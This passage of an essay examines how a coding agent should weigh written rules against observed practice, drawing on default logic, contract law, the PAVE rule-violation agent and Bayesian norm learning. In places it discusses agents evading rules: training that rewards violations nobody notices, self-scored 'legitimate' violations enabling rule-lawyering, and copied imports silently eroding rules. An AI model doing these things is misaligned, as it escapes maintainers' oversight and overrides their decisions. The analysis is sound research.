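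NormGym contains no written rule that conflicts with the norm, so it doesn't test a precedence rule directly. Its norms are also much stranger than a coding convention. But a practice-first agent has to know the practice, and these models follow a norm far more reliably when someone states it. The model made almost no use of the 173 unpunished moves, which resemble 107 approved imports.

### What silence shows

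Even an agent that read its community perfectly would have trouble interpreting a lack of objection, because a record of unpunished behaviour mixes what people accept with what they missed. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) describes this problem in the training of AI systems, where reviewers read only some transcripts and training penalises a violation only if someone or something notices it.

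Silence is stronger evidence when people are looking closely. Suppose again that contributors added the 107 imports after the rule. Let q be the chance that someone notices a forbidden import and objects, and assume that the cases are independent. If the rule is still in force, the chance that all 107 pass without objection is (1 − q)^107. With q at 5%, this is about 0.4%, so the silence would be strong evidence that nobody enforces the rule any more. With q at 0.5%, it is about 58%, so the silence would be very weak evidence. The evidence is weaker still if one developer added a hundred of the imports in a single change, because reviewers then had only one chance to object to them.

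People also stay silent to avoid the consequences of objecting. A reviewer may dislike an import but approve it anyway because the release is due that afternoon. Leibo and colleagues describe populations in which many people dislike the prevailing norm but say nothing because they think the consequences of speaking up would be too severe. Once those consequences become milder, they can abandon the norm quickly. Until then, a practice-first agent would count all of them as supporters.

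Another problem is that the agent's own work becomes part of the practice. In the 2024 theory, an actor's own past behaviour counts as precedent, as other people's does. Suppose a project has 60 direct imports and 40 wrapper calls, and an agent that copies the majority writes the next 100 pieces of JSON code. Direct imports then rise from 60% to 80% of the total, although no person has chosen one since the agent arrived. Leibo and colleagues argue that an individual can't change a convention alone, because one person sets too few precedents. This safeguard is much weaker against a coding agent that runs in hundreds of sessions at once and makes the same choice in each.

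The view also makes it hard to change a practice on purpose. Leibo and colleagues distinguish laws from other norms by their capacity for deliberate change. But a rule written to change a practice conflicts with that practice at first, and a practice-first agent would follow the practice. In the project that was removing the MUI library, such an agent would have kept adding MUI imports for as long as most of the code used them.

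An agent that puts the community's practice ahead of its explicit rules has little reason to twist a rule's wording, since it can say openly that it is following the practice. The greater danger is that rules will lose their force without anyone noticing, unless the agent reports when it departs from them. A defender of this view can answer that an unenforced rule had already lost its force before the agent departed from it, but this assumes that people left the rule unenforced because they consented to its being ignored.

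A better defence is to rely on sanctions instead of frequency, because sanctions carry information about approval. An agent that learned only from sanctions would ignore its own unreviewed imports, however many there were. In the MUI project, it would change how it writes imports as soon as a maintainer rejected one. It would also have to mention the written rule whenever it departed from it, because approval from a reviewer who didn't know about the conflict shows very little.

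This version avoids most of the objections, but practice alone no longer overrides the rule. If the agent departs from the rule only when people entitled to change it have knowingly approved the departure, it is close to following a decision to amend the rule. A defender of strict priority could accept that, as long as someone also updated the file. This version also requires a record of how people reacted to departures. If nobody reviewed the 107 imports, the agent has no such record and needs some other way to decide.

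## The view that the rule holds unless an exception is established

If nobody reviewed the 107 imports, the agent can still presume that the JSON rule holds and follow it unless a recognised exception applies.

Most people treat rules this way without thinking about it. A driver who crosses the centre line to get round a parked lorry still accepts the rule about which side to drive on. The difficulty is deciding which exceptions count as "recognised". The rule has no force if the agent can recognise any exception it likes, but if it can recognise only those in the text, the view is the same as strict priority.

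### Default rules, exceptions and superiority

In ordinary deductive logic, a new fact never overturns a conclusion that already follows, so this logic is a poor fit for a rule such as "birds fly". Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) point out in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning* that the bird may be an ostrich, may be ill or dead, or may have its feet stuck in concrete. Somebody can always think of another exception, so nobody can write them all into the rule in advance.

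Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, lets a reasoner draw conclusions provisionally. A default rule has a prerequisite, one or more justifications and a consequent. The reasoner accepts the consequent if it can derive the prerequisite and can't derive the negation of any justification. For example, given the default rule that birds fly, a reasoner that knows only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies. If it then learns that Tweety is an ostrich, and that ostriches don't fly, it withdraws the conclusion but keeps the rule.

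Two default rules can also lead to opposite conclusions. A superiority relation states which of them wins when both apply.

Suppose that a project's maintainers decide to allow encoding/json in the export folder, where the code produces indented JSON for people to read. The project now has two rules and a ranking:

- r1: If a file is business code, it must not import encoding/json.
- r2: If a file is in the export folder, it may import encoding/json.
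- r2 > r1, meaning that r2 defeats r1 whenever both apply.

Take two business code files, export/report.go and billing/invoice.go. For the first file, the derivation runs as follows:

1. The file is business code, so r1 supports a ban.
2. The file is in the export folder, so r2 supports a permission.
3. The ban and the permission contradict each other. Since r2 > r1, r2 defeats r1.
4. The agent may import encoding/json in export/report.go.

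For billing/invoice.go, the first step is the same, but the agent can't derive that the file is in the export folder, so nothing defeats r1 and the agent has to use the wrapper. Without the ranking, the agent could defend either conclusion about export/report.go and would have no reason to prefer one.

On this view, the ban applies unless the exception, r2, is established. An agent that doesn't know which folder a file belongs to follows the ban, because it can't derive a fact that r2 requires. The 107 imports make no difference, since they aren't a condition of either rule.

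Someone could add a third rule, r3, that permits any import found in most of the business code. The same logic would produce the practice view if r3 ranked above r1, and strict priority if it ranked below. The logic is therefore neutral between the views, which differ in who may add and rank rules such as r2 and r3.

### Exceptions that people state

The simplest way to establish an exception is for the person who made the rule to add it. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) works this out for an agent that receives a stream of instructions from one person. In the paper's example, a sister said weeks ago "Do not help me cook" and now says "Help me cook these vegetables."

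The Defeasible Deontic Inheritance Calculus represents each statement by the behaviour it concerns, the context, the time and a verdict, which is obligatory, optional or impermissible. The agent then uses inheritance to infer what the speaker thinks about cases she hasn't mentioned. A ban passes down to more specific behaviour, so a ban on helping to cook is also a ban on helping to cook vegetables. A duty passes up to more general behaviour, so someone who must wear a helmet must also wear head protection. One behaviour is more specific than another if doing the first implies doing the second.

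Two statements conflict if inheritance leads to inconsistent verdicts on the same behaviour in the same context. To resolve conflicts, Olson and colleagues made each inference a default rule that a contradictory later statement can block. For bans and permissions, the order of the statements then matters:

- The sister says "You cannot cook on Monday" and later "Helping cook in the morning is optional." The permission creates an exception for helping on Monday morning. Other kinds of cooking stay forbidden.
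- She first says that helping to cook on Monday is optional and later says "You cannot cook in the morning." The ban cancels the permission for Monday morning.

Earlier systems commonly broke ties by preferring the more specific norm, the more recent one or the one from the higher authority. Olson and colleagues call specificity a red herring. They argue that when the more specific norm wins regardless of which came first, the two norms never conflicted. For example, someone who must cook on Monday but must not cook vegetables can cook something else. When two norms do conflict, the more recent one wins.

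This reading makes sense when one person changes her mind, but it is riskier for an instruction file. Suppose a maintainer permits encoding/json in the export folder in March, and a colleague adds the general ban in June without knowing about the permission. Under the calculus, the June ban cancels the March exception, although nobody meant it to. The agent would also have to consult the version history, because the lines in a file may not be in the order they were written. The later line would win even if it came from a junior contributor, since the calculus doesn't represent differences in authority. Its designers left combining the norms of several people and institutions for future work.

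The calculus accepts only statements as input. The 107 imports aren't statements, so they can't create an exception, however many there are. Olson and colleagues proved that their rules resolve the conflicts as intended but did not test them on an agent.

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026), a successor paper, uses norms as guard rails on plans. The agent chooses a plan for reasons other than the norms and carries it out only if it can establish that the person concerned would permit it. In the paper's example, Karli says "Do not share my medical records", and after her wedding she adds that the agent may tell her husband about her prescriptions.

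The designers first choose a default for cases that nobody has mentioned. For sensitive acts such as sharing medical records, the agent treats everything as forbidden until someone permits it. For ordinary acts such as walking, it treats everything as permitted until someone forbids it. The rules for conflicts are stricter about permissions than about bans:

1. A later permission creates an exception to a ban only if the ban covers everything that the permission covers.
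2. A later ban cancels an earlier permission if the ban is at least as broad.
3. A ban that is narrower than a permission, or only partly overlaps with it, wins wherever both apply, and the order doesn't matter.

These rules make it hard to derive an exception from a vague permission. If a maintainer adds "You may use any package from the standard library", the ban on encoding/json still holds because the permission is broader than the ban. To lift it, she has to permit encoding/json itself. But a coding agent would need the permissive default, since no instruction file lists everything the agent may do. A ban that names only encoding/json would then leave every other JSON library permitted, a gap that strict priority can't close either.

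Olson and colleagues built the rules into SocialBot, a chat program that learns people's preferences and whom it may tell about them. They tested it on 1,536 short dialogues they constructed to cover every type of conflict, and it answered correctly in all of them. In one dialogue, Plato says he likes juice and soda. He forbids the program to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, and then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct answer is "I can't say." The ban takes precedence because neither rule contains the other. The permission covers only juice but applies to everyone, while the ban covers all drinks but applies only to Socrates.

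Many people would probably read Plato's last remark as an exception to the ban. The researchers supplied the correct answers themselves, so the perfect score shows that SocialBot applies their theory to simple sentences without error, but not that the theory matches what speakers mean. Their statistical test compared the program with random guessing among five responses, which is a very low bar. They acknowledge that the test involved a single kind of action and that the program can't weigh the norms of several people. None of the dialogues included people saying one thing and doing another, which is the conflict a hybrid agent faces.

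### Exceptions that nobody has stated

Bench-Capon and Modgil think that an agent sometimes has to break a rule even though nobody has stated an exception. They start from an example by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A town could enforce the rule with bollards, and a programmer could prove that no car will get in. But if somebody has a heart attack in the park, the bollards keep out the ambulance. The rule was meant to protect people in the park, and in this case following it endangers one of them.

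Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. People adopt a norm because it promotes certain values, such as safety.
2. In an open environment, situations arise that the norm's designer didn't foresee.
3. In some of them, following the norm harms the values it was meant to promote.
4. An agent can recognise these situations only if it can reason about the values and not just the norm.

To reason this way, the agent works out which values each available action would promote or harm, given what others might do, and then chooses according to a ranking of those values. Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate this with the British rule that drivers keep to the left, which promotes safety and progress. In their example, a stationary obstacle blocks the lane. The driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, and an oncoming driver has the same five choices, so there are 25 combinations.

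If the driver stops, everyone is safe but the journey ends there. If the driver changes lane while another car is approaching, the result depends on whether that car stops, so most people would wait. If the road is clear, changing lane lets the driver continue without endangering anyone, whereas mounting the pavement might still injure a pedestrian. The driver can therefore use this reasoning to decide both whether to break the rule and how to break it.

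The same method applies to the JSON example. Suppose the new feature needs indented JSON, which none of the listed wrappers produces. Importing encoding/json directly would provide it but defeat the rule's purposes. The agent could instead propose adding a wrapper for indented JSON to the shared file. The feature would then work without an exception to the rule, and a later switch of library would still mean editing only one file.

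This only works if the agent knows the rule's purpose, and Zarzycki's census found that most directives in instruction files don't give one. The agent also needs an acceptable ranking of values. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest deriving it from court decisions, or from fables and parables, which were written to promote particular rankings. For software projects, the nearest equivalent would be maintainers' past decisions. But an agent that guesses the purpose wrong could break a good rule and have a plausible argument for doing so, and Bench-Capon and Modgil report no experiment measuring how often this happens.

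### A test for legitimate violations

Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, built and tested an agent that decides for itself when a violation is justified. The name stands for its four modules, Perception, Assessment, Verdict and Emulation, most of whose work consists of prompts to a language model:

1. Perception records dangers, what other agents are doing, and whether an authority such as a traffic officer is nearby.
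2. Assessment produces five scores from 1 to 100. They cover the risk of breaking the rule, what others do, what others think one should do, the benefit of a violation, and its legitimacy.
3. Verdict compares the legitimacy score with a threshold. If the score is lower, the agent must comply, whatever the other four scores are.
4. Emulation carries out the decision and limits any violation to the rule that stands in the way. The agents nearby see what happened.

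The legitimacy score depends on whether following the rule would cause real harm, whether the proposed violation is as small as possible, and whether the agent could achieve the same result within the rules. The threshold varies with the agent's assigned personality, so a cautious agent needs a better justification than a reckless one.

The researchers tested the design in a simulated town with traffic lights. In one scenario, a fire breaks out in a café and the agents can escape by crossing against a red light. In another, traffic officers along the route order them to hold back. In the third, the agents are 15 minutes late for a meeting and see others jaywalk.

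With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the agents in the café broke no traffic rules before the fire. During the fire, they chose to break one in 81% of their decisions, and they complied again soon after leaving the danger area. A standard agent with memory and planning but without the four modules chose to break a rule in only 12% of its decisions. It rated the fire about as important as a red light, and some of its copies queued at the crossing during the fire.

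The researchers also removed the legitimacy threshold to see what it contributed:

| Share of decisions in which the agent… | Full PAVE | PAVE without the threshold | Standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| broke rules unrelated to the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| obeyed the officers | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| copied the jaywalkers | 4% | 39% | 58% |

The last row is the closest to the JSON example. The agents saw others break the rule without consequences, and PAVE included this in its score for what others do. But being common doesn't make a violation necessary, so the threshold blocked it. An agent with this design wouldn't import encoding/json merely because the code does so in 107 places.

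The results on officers show that a person can overrule an exception the agent has accepted. Near an officer, the agents usually followed the rule even when their own legitimacy score was above the threshold. At the unsupervised exit, they broke it about as often as in the scenario without officers.

Thirty human raters also found PAVE's reasoning more plausible than the standard agent's, with average scores of 5.8 and 3.4 out of 7. But the evidence is limited to simple cases with obvious answers, such as whether a fire or being late for a meeting justifies an exception. The tests used handwritten rules and models from 2024, and didn't include disputed emergencies or authorities that disagree.

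A more basic weakness is that the agent's own model scores the legitimacy of the violation it is considering. The threshold is also an instruction in the prompt, so nothing outside the model enforces it. If the model overestimates the harm of complying or overlooks an alternative, the violation meets the threshold. This allows rule-lawyering, in which an agent under pressure to finish a task finds a reason to treat its case as an exception.

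### Who may add an exception

In an emergency, the agent may have to establish the exception itself because nobody else can do it in time. With the JSON rule, there is plenty of time, so the agent can look for an exception that somebody else has established. There are three main candidates for who or what can establish one.

If only the rule's author can establish an exception, the agent needs a statement such as r2. This requirement is easy to audit and leaves little room for rule-lawyering. The calculus of Olson and colleagues assumes it. A maintainer can add a line to an instruction file in less than a minute. But authors forget to write down exceptions that everyone on the team knows, and an author who has left writes none. The agent would then keep applying a stale rule, just as it would under strict priority.

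If any observed pattern can establish an exception, the 107 imports are enough. But that exception would cover most of the business code, leaving little of the rule. The rule would lose its force through the agent's own copying, as it would under the practice view, while the agent could still claim to respect it. Bench-Capon and Modgil also don't recommend data mining for finding exceptions, because a norm found in data derives its authority from the number of cases that support it, and exceptional cases are rare. In law, by contrast, a single decision by a sufficiently senior court can create an exception.

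The third candidate is a pattern that someone with authority knowingly tolerated. Suppose a maintainer who knows the rule has reviewed ten direct imports in the export folder and approved each one. Nobody has written r2, but the maintainer has acted as if it existed. This candidate seems the most attractive because it allows unwritten exceptions without counting violations that nobody noticed. American contract law has used a version of it for decades, and its critics have found a problem that also applies to agents.

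### Contract terms and what the parties do

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that American states have adopted, with some variations, for sales and other commercial transactions. Section 1-303 deals with contracts whose parties don't do what the document says. The text in force in New York, in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), distinguishes three kinds of practice:

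- Course of performance is how the parties repeatedly carry out the contract in question. It counts only if the other party knows what is happening, has an opportunity to object, and accepts it or lets it pass without objection.
- Course of dealing is how the same parties behaved in earlier transactions with each other.
- Usage of trade is a practice so regular in a place or trade that people can expect others to follow it.

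A court must first try to read the contract and the practice as consistent. If no reasonable reading allows this, the express terms take priority, followed by course of performance, course of dealing and usage of trade, in that order. Under this ranking, practice fills gaps in the express terms but doesn't override them. But under the next subsection, course of performance can help show that a party has waived or modified a term, subject to the rules on modification and waiver in section 2-209.

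A contract might require delivery of cotton on the first of every month. For six months, the seller delivers on the fifth, and the buyer knowingly accepts the late cotton without complaint. In the seventh month, prices have fallen and the buyer wants to get out of the contract, so he claims a breach when the cotton arrives on the fifth. The contract still requires delivery on the first, and the six late deliveries don't change its meaning. But the seller can use them as evidence that the buyer gave up his right to insist on the date.

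Only course of performance has this additional role, so the seller can't establish a waiver under this subsection merely by showing that every other cotton seller is late too. The knowledge requirement also resolves much of the uncertainty about silence. If the buyer's warehouse never recorded the delivery dates, his failure to object doesn't count.

In the JSON example, the original 107 imports predate the rule. Under section 1-303, they correspond at most to course of dealing or usage of trade, which can help to interpret an unclear rule but can't override a clear one. The ten imports that the maintainer reviewed are much closer to course of performance. Imports that contributors merged without review don't come as close, even if they came after the rule.

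To prevent surprise, the section also requires a party who wants to rely on a usage of trade in court to give the other side enough notice. An agent could similarly use its closing message to name the exception it relied on and the approvals that support it. The maintainer could then reject the exception before other work depends on it.

### Tolerance without a change of mind

The buyer in the cotton example might object that he was being patient with a supplier he wanted to keep, and never gave up anything. The law professor Lisa Bernstein made this objection to the Code in *Merchant law in a merchant court* (1996). The Code assumes that the parties' conduct is the best evidence of what they meant by their written terms. Bernstein argues that conduct need not reflect that meaning, because merchants can have good reasons to write one thing and do another.

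She distinguishes the norms merchants follow to preserve a relationship from the norms that apply when it ends. While two merchants want to continue trading, they overlook late deliveries and adjust the price when something goes wrong. Once the relationship has broken down, they may want a judge to apply the contract as written. A court that treats their earlier flexibility as part of the contract applies the first kind of norm to a dispute that calls for the second.

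Her evidence came from the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body that has arbitrated disputes between its members since 1896. Its arbitrators work in the industry and know its customs far better than a judge does, so they should be best placed to infer the parties' intentions from their conduct. Yet they don't let trade practice or the parties' past conduct vary the written terms of a contract.

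Bernstein (2001), in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry*, found the same approach among cotton traders. In arbitration records from 1944 to 1990, traders routinely accepted late payment or delivery, extended deadlines and took substitute goods, often several times before one of them filed a claim. Traders are patient partly because they often can't tell whether a partner has cheated or had bad luck with the weather, and punishing every failure would ruin good relationships.

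The cotton tribunals nevertheless applied the contracts as written. In a 1957 case, a seller claimed that the buyer's employee had told him he "could take all the time needed to make delivery." The appeal board held that the contracts specified a definite date and that the parties should have put any different agreement in writing.

According to Bernstein, this strictness makes it safer to be flexible. A buyer who knows that a court may treat his patience as a waiver has a reason to object to the first late delivery, but he can safely be generous if he knows that the tribunal will ignore his patience. The records and her surveys of the trade document this generosity, while the claim that the Code would discourage it is a plausible inference from the incentives.

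One danger of strict enforcement is that a buyer could accept late deliveries for years and then sue over all of them when it suits him. Bernstein replies that the cotton industry's short deadlines for objections and claims limit how far back the buyer can go. Gillette (2004) summarises a broader reply to Bernstein from defenders of the Code. They think that custom matters widely in commerce, and that Bernstein has shown at most that relying on it is the worse strategy under certain conditions.

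Some of those conditions hold in software projects. Maintainers and contributors usually want to keep working together, and a maintainer can change a written rule very easily. A reviewer who lets a forbidden import through on the afternoon of a release may be doing a colleague a favour. If agents conclude from three such favours that the rule no longer applies, the reviewer can keep it in force only by rejecting every forbidden import.

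This complicates the test for silent erosion, under which an author who knowingly lets a rule lapse has made a decision. A maintainer can knowingly approve ten imports that break the rule, one at a time, without ever deciding to give it up. If the agent counts those approvals as a waiver, the rule disappears without its author having chosen to drop it. For the approvals to count as a waiver, the maintainer must therefore both know about the departures and intend to change the rule.

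In a contract dispute, each party is there to defend its own reading of the terms. A project's instruction file, however, may have no active author whose wishes need protecting. In that case, the choices of the people who now review the code may be the best guide available.

A reasonable compromise is to interpret tolerance narrowly. If a maintainer approved a direct import in export/report.go, the agent can leave that import alone when it edits the file. If the maintainer explained that the wrapper can't produce indented output, the exception extends to other files with the same need until someone adds a suitable wrapper, but not to billing/invoice.go. The agent can also propose adding the exception to the instruction file, so the maintainer can say if the approval was only a one-off. Under this interpretation, the rule still applies to the next file even after ten one-off approvals.

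The agent still has to judge whether the maintainer knew about the rule and what the approval meant. It can tell both from a comment such as "direct import is fine here, the wrapper can't indent", but neither from an approval given without comment five minutes before a release. Many approvals fall between these two, but the derivation for export/report.go requires a yes or no on whether r2 exists.

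## The view that rule and behaviour should be weighed as evidence

With confidence weighting, the agent can treat the maintainer's hurried approval as evidence that the rule has an exception, decide how strong that evidence is, and act on the resulting probability. It can weigh the written rule and the 107 imports in the same way, so it may not need a yes or no answer on whether the exception exists.

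The case for this view is that people's words and actions are both imperfect signs of what they want. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may say it only to impress her friends, in which case a household robot should make cake. Or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation, in which case toast is better. A robot that always follows her words, or always follows her actions, will get one of these cases wrong.

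An agent can often tell whether the rule or the existing code deserves more trust. A rule that an active maintainer added last week is better evidence than one whose author left four years ago, and imports that reviewers discussed are better evidence than imports nobody read. Weighting lets the agent use this information, whereas strict priority and the practice view both fix which source prevails before the agent looks at the case. Strict priority is the extreme form of weighting, in which the agent is already certain of the rule and follows it whatever the code does.

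### Inferring a norm from behaviour

The standard way to combine such evidence is Bayes' rule. If N is the hypothesis that a norm is in force and D is the behaviour the agent has seen, then

P(N | D) = P(D | N) × P(N) / P(D).

P(N), the prior, is the agent's confidence in the norm before seeing the behaviour. P(D | N), the likelihood, is the probability of that behaviour if the norm is in force. Seeing the behaviour raises the agent's confidence in the norm if that behaviour would have been less likely without the norm.

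Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that learn norms this way. Each learner assumes that everyone else follows a shared set of norms and otherwise pursues their own interests. It then works through four steps:

1. It starts with a low prior for every norm on a list of candidates.
2. For each candidate, it calculates how valuable each action would be to an agent that obeyed that norm. The more valuable the action, the more likely the learner expects it to be.
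3. It watches what the others do, multiplies its confidence in each norm by the probability of that behaviour under the norm, and rescales the results.
4. It obeys every norm whose probability exceeds a threshold.

An agent that walks past ripe apples on someone else's land is giving up food. A ban on taking other people's apples explains this much better than self-interest does, so an observer becomes more confident that the ban exists.

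In the main experiment, a learner watched three experienced agents gather apples beside a river that gradually became polluted. The experienced agents followed five norms, and the learner considered 68 possible norms. It became confident of most of the five within 300 steps, while earlier methods that learned by trial and error needed millions. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. For example, it wrongly concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. It had never seen anyone move at that pollution level because the experienced agents cleaned the river before it got that dirty.

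The learner also missed a real norm. The farmer had to pay the cleaner in apples, which meant running after the cleaner, and the farmer often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in this duty was only 0.4. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that when a norm was hard to follow, the learner often inferred that it didn't exist, although many human obligations are hard to follow and still in force.

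In another experiment, agents died and were replaced by newcomers who didn't know the norms. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group forgot all its original obligations even when they lived for 600. One likely reason is that agents redrew which norms to follow every ten steps and so abandoned duties partway through, leaving others with less evidence that the duties existed. This resembles silent erosion, except that these agents had no written rule to go back to.

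### The written rule as evidence

A written rule can enter the same calculation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) shows how to do this for reward functions, the numerical scores a robot uses to rank outcomes. It treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what she wants, interpreted in the context for which she wrote it.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target, preferably over dirt paths rather than grass. The designer scores the types of terrain and tests her scores on maps with dirt and grass, where they work. She never considers lava, so the scores don't penalise it, and a robot that takes them literally may drive straight through it.

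The method assumes that designers tend to write scores that work well where they test them:

P(written | true) ∝ exp(β × V).

Here V is how well a robot that followed the written scores would do on the test maps, as judged by the designer's true goals, and β measures how good the designer is at writing scores. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible set of true goals, given the written scores. On maps without lava, a goal that penalises lava and a goal that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so the written scores give no evidence for one over the other. The robot therefore remains uncertain about what the designer thinks of lava, and avoids it by planning for the worst plausible case.

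In one approximation, the robot works out how it would behave on the test maps under the written scores, then treats the result as if it had watched a person behave that way β times. This puts the written scores and the person's behaviour in the same units.

In simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the scores literally. Both robots did worse when the designer had scored the output of a program that classified terrain. The program could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot had more trouble inferring the true goals because it was planning on terrain that was already classified. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also assumes that designers make a simple kind of random error, but real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

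On this view, the JSON rule is strong evidence about the ordinary conversions its author had in mind but weak evidence about indented output, which the author may never have considered. Like the defeasible view, this one allows unwritten exceptions, but the agent doesn't have to prove that one exists.

The strength of a written instruction as evidence depends on how likely it is to be out of date. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures the value of a task description by the number of examples that would improve predictions equally. In the paper's model, the task is to predict a quantity from five inputs. A very precise description that certainly concerns the right task is worth about 106 examples. If there is a 10% chance that it concerns some other task, it is worth fewer than five, and making it more precise barely helps. Examples restore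 much of its value because they show whether it fits the task. After 100 examples, the description is worth about 84 further examples.

This supports checking a rule against the code before relying on it. But the examples in the model always come from the right task, with only random noise. In a codebase, the examples may themselves be violations, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the rule or the code is wrong.

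### Importance is different from probability

An agent also needs to know how bad each mistake would be. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) gave each norm a weight for its importance and had a simulated vacuum robot minimise the total weight of its violations. Keeping the rooms clean had a weight of 1, not interrupting a person on the phone 5, avoiding damage to itself 200, and keeping people from injury 40,000. The robot could suspend a norm for one step at a time, but each suspension added the norm's weight to the total, with later steps counting slightly less.

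The robot waited for a puddle that could damage it to evaporate, because waiting three steps carried a penalty of 2.97, compared with 200 for vacuuming it up. It vacuumed up broken glass despite the damage to itself, because leaving the glass for even one step carried a penalty of at least 5,001, given the 12.5% chance that a person would walk in and get hurt.

In the last scenario the robot could warn the person, who might be on the phone. The expected penalty for interrupting was 3.96, and never cleaning up the glass added a penalty of 100. The total of 103.96 was still below 200, so the robot gave the warning and left the glass where it was.

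These weights don't measure whether a norm is in force. The robot is certain that all four norms apply and only has to decide which to break. A hybrid agent facing the JSON rule, by contrast, knows what the rule requires but not whether anyone still wants it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents combine weight and uncertainty by multiplying the penalty for violating a norm by the probability that the norm exists, and subtracting the result from their reward.

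For a single rule, let p be the probability that it is in force, B the harm from breaking it if it is, and F the harm from following it if it has lapsed. The agent should break the rule only if (1 − p)F is greater than pB. F is close to zero for a wrapper that still works, so the agent should use the wrapper even if the rule has probably lapsed. F is larger for the outdated print() instruction.

*Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) also describes an algorithm that learns the weights by watching people. It looks for weights that make the best available behaviour as close as possible to what people did. This is risky for a hybrid agent. If developers skip the wrappers whenever they are in a hurry, the algorithm will give the wrapper rule little weight, even if the maintainers who have to switch libraries later would say it matters more.

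### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an agent starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the JSON rule is in force. It assumes that a developer who needs JSON conversion will import encoding/json directly with probability 0.2 if the rule is in force and 0.6 if it has lapsed. Each direct import is three times as likely if the rule has lapsed, so it divides the odds in the rule's favour by three.

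| Departures since the rule was written | Odds for the rule if all are independent | Odds for the rule if all copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 1 | 33 to 1 | 33 to 1 |
| 4 | 99 to 81 | 33 to 1 |
| 5 | 99 to 243 | 33 to 1 |

Four independent departures leave the odds slightly in the rule's favour. After the fifth, the agent thinks there is a 71% chance that the rule has lapsed. But if breaking a live rule is ten times as bad as following a lapsed one, the agent should keep following the rule until the odds in its favour fall below 1 to 10, which takes seven departures.

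Compliance is also evidence. On the same assumptions, a developer calls the wrapper with probability 0.8 if the rule is in force and 0.4 if it has lapsed, so each call doubles the odds that the rule is in force. Three wrapper calls alongside the five departures bring those odds back to 792 to 243, or more than 3 to 1. An agent that searches only for the forbidden import will miss this evidence.

The original 107 imports don't belong in the calculation, because they predate the rule and are equally likely whether or not it has since lapsed. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports a similar result from a controlled experiment on learning from examples. Examples that fitted both candidate tasks provided no evidence, while the evidence from examples that distinguished the tasks grew in proportion to their number. An agent that mistakenly counted all 107 imports as independent departures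 would conclude that the rule had lapsed, at odds of about 10⁴⁹ to 1.

### When the evidence is copied

Multiplying the odds for each departure is valid only if the departures are independent once we know whether the rule is in force. Suppose one developer imports encoding/json directly and a coding agent copies the pattern into four more files. The agent would have copied whatever it found, so the four copies are equally likely whether or not the rule is in force. The five imports therefore count as one departure, and the odds stay at 33 to 1 for the rule.

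An agent that overlooks the copying will calculate 99 to 243 and add a sixth import. The next agent will count six departures and get 99 to 729. Each agent applies Bayes' theorem correctly to its own assumptions and ends up more confident than the last, although only one person ever departed from the rule. Treating copies as independent evidence can therefore erode the rule without anyone noticing.

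*The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) makes a similar correction in studying how far a model's performance on the examples in its prompt carries over to new cases. Its guarantees depend on an effective number of examples, which treats many passages from one document as a single heavily weighted block. This number is at most 1 divided by the sum of the blocks' squared shares. If 100 imports come from five developers who each copied their own code 20 times, each developer's block has a share of 0.2, so the effective number is at most five.

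The version history can reveal some copies, such as 50 imports that arrived in one change. Other shared causes are harder to find. Two sessions of the same model may both choose encoding/json because the model learned in training that Go programmers generally use it. In the history, these look like independent choices.

### Retreating when the sources conflict

Copying is one example of a misspecified model, meaning a model that makes a false assumption about how the evidence came about. Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied what happens when an agent infers one reward function from a person's words and another from her actions, and the two conflict. The textbook method multiplies their likelihoods:

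p(θ | θ₁, θ₂) ∝ p(θ) × p(θ₁ | θ) × p(θ₂ | θ).

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two inferred reward functions and θ is the true one. If both likelihoods are narrow and peak far apart, every candidate for θ has a very low likelihood under at least one of them. Rescaling the tiny products to add up to 1 can then give high confidence in an answer that neither source supports. For example, if both sources have normally distributed errors of the same size, the result centres on the average of θ₁ and θ₂, and its spread is the same however far apart they are.

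Krasheninnikov and colleagues think an agent in this position should become less certain. At least one of its models is confidently wrong, and it doesn't know which. They propose four properties for the combined distribution:

- It should include every mixture in which each feature of the reward takes its value from one source or the other, since either source may be wrong about some features and right about others.
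- It should include the trade-offs between the two sources. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually books cheap ones, an assistant should consider the flights in between.
- It should be informative where the sources agree. If both lead to the same behaviour, most of the distribution should too.
- It should be balanced, so that the behaviour each source recommends comes up about equally often.

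Multitask Inverse Reward Design compares behaviour instead of averaging numbers. It picks a random proportion, say 70 to 30, and simulates an agent that follows one reward function in 70% of runs and the other in the rest. It then finds a single reward function that would explain this mixture of behaviour. Repeating this with other proportions gives a broad distribution that covers both sources and the behaviour between them. Following any reward function in the distribution is provably no worse, in the worst case, than following the worse of the two sources.

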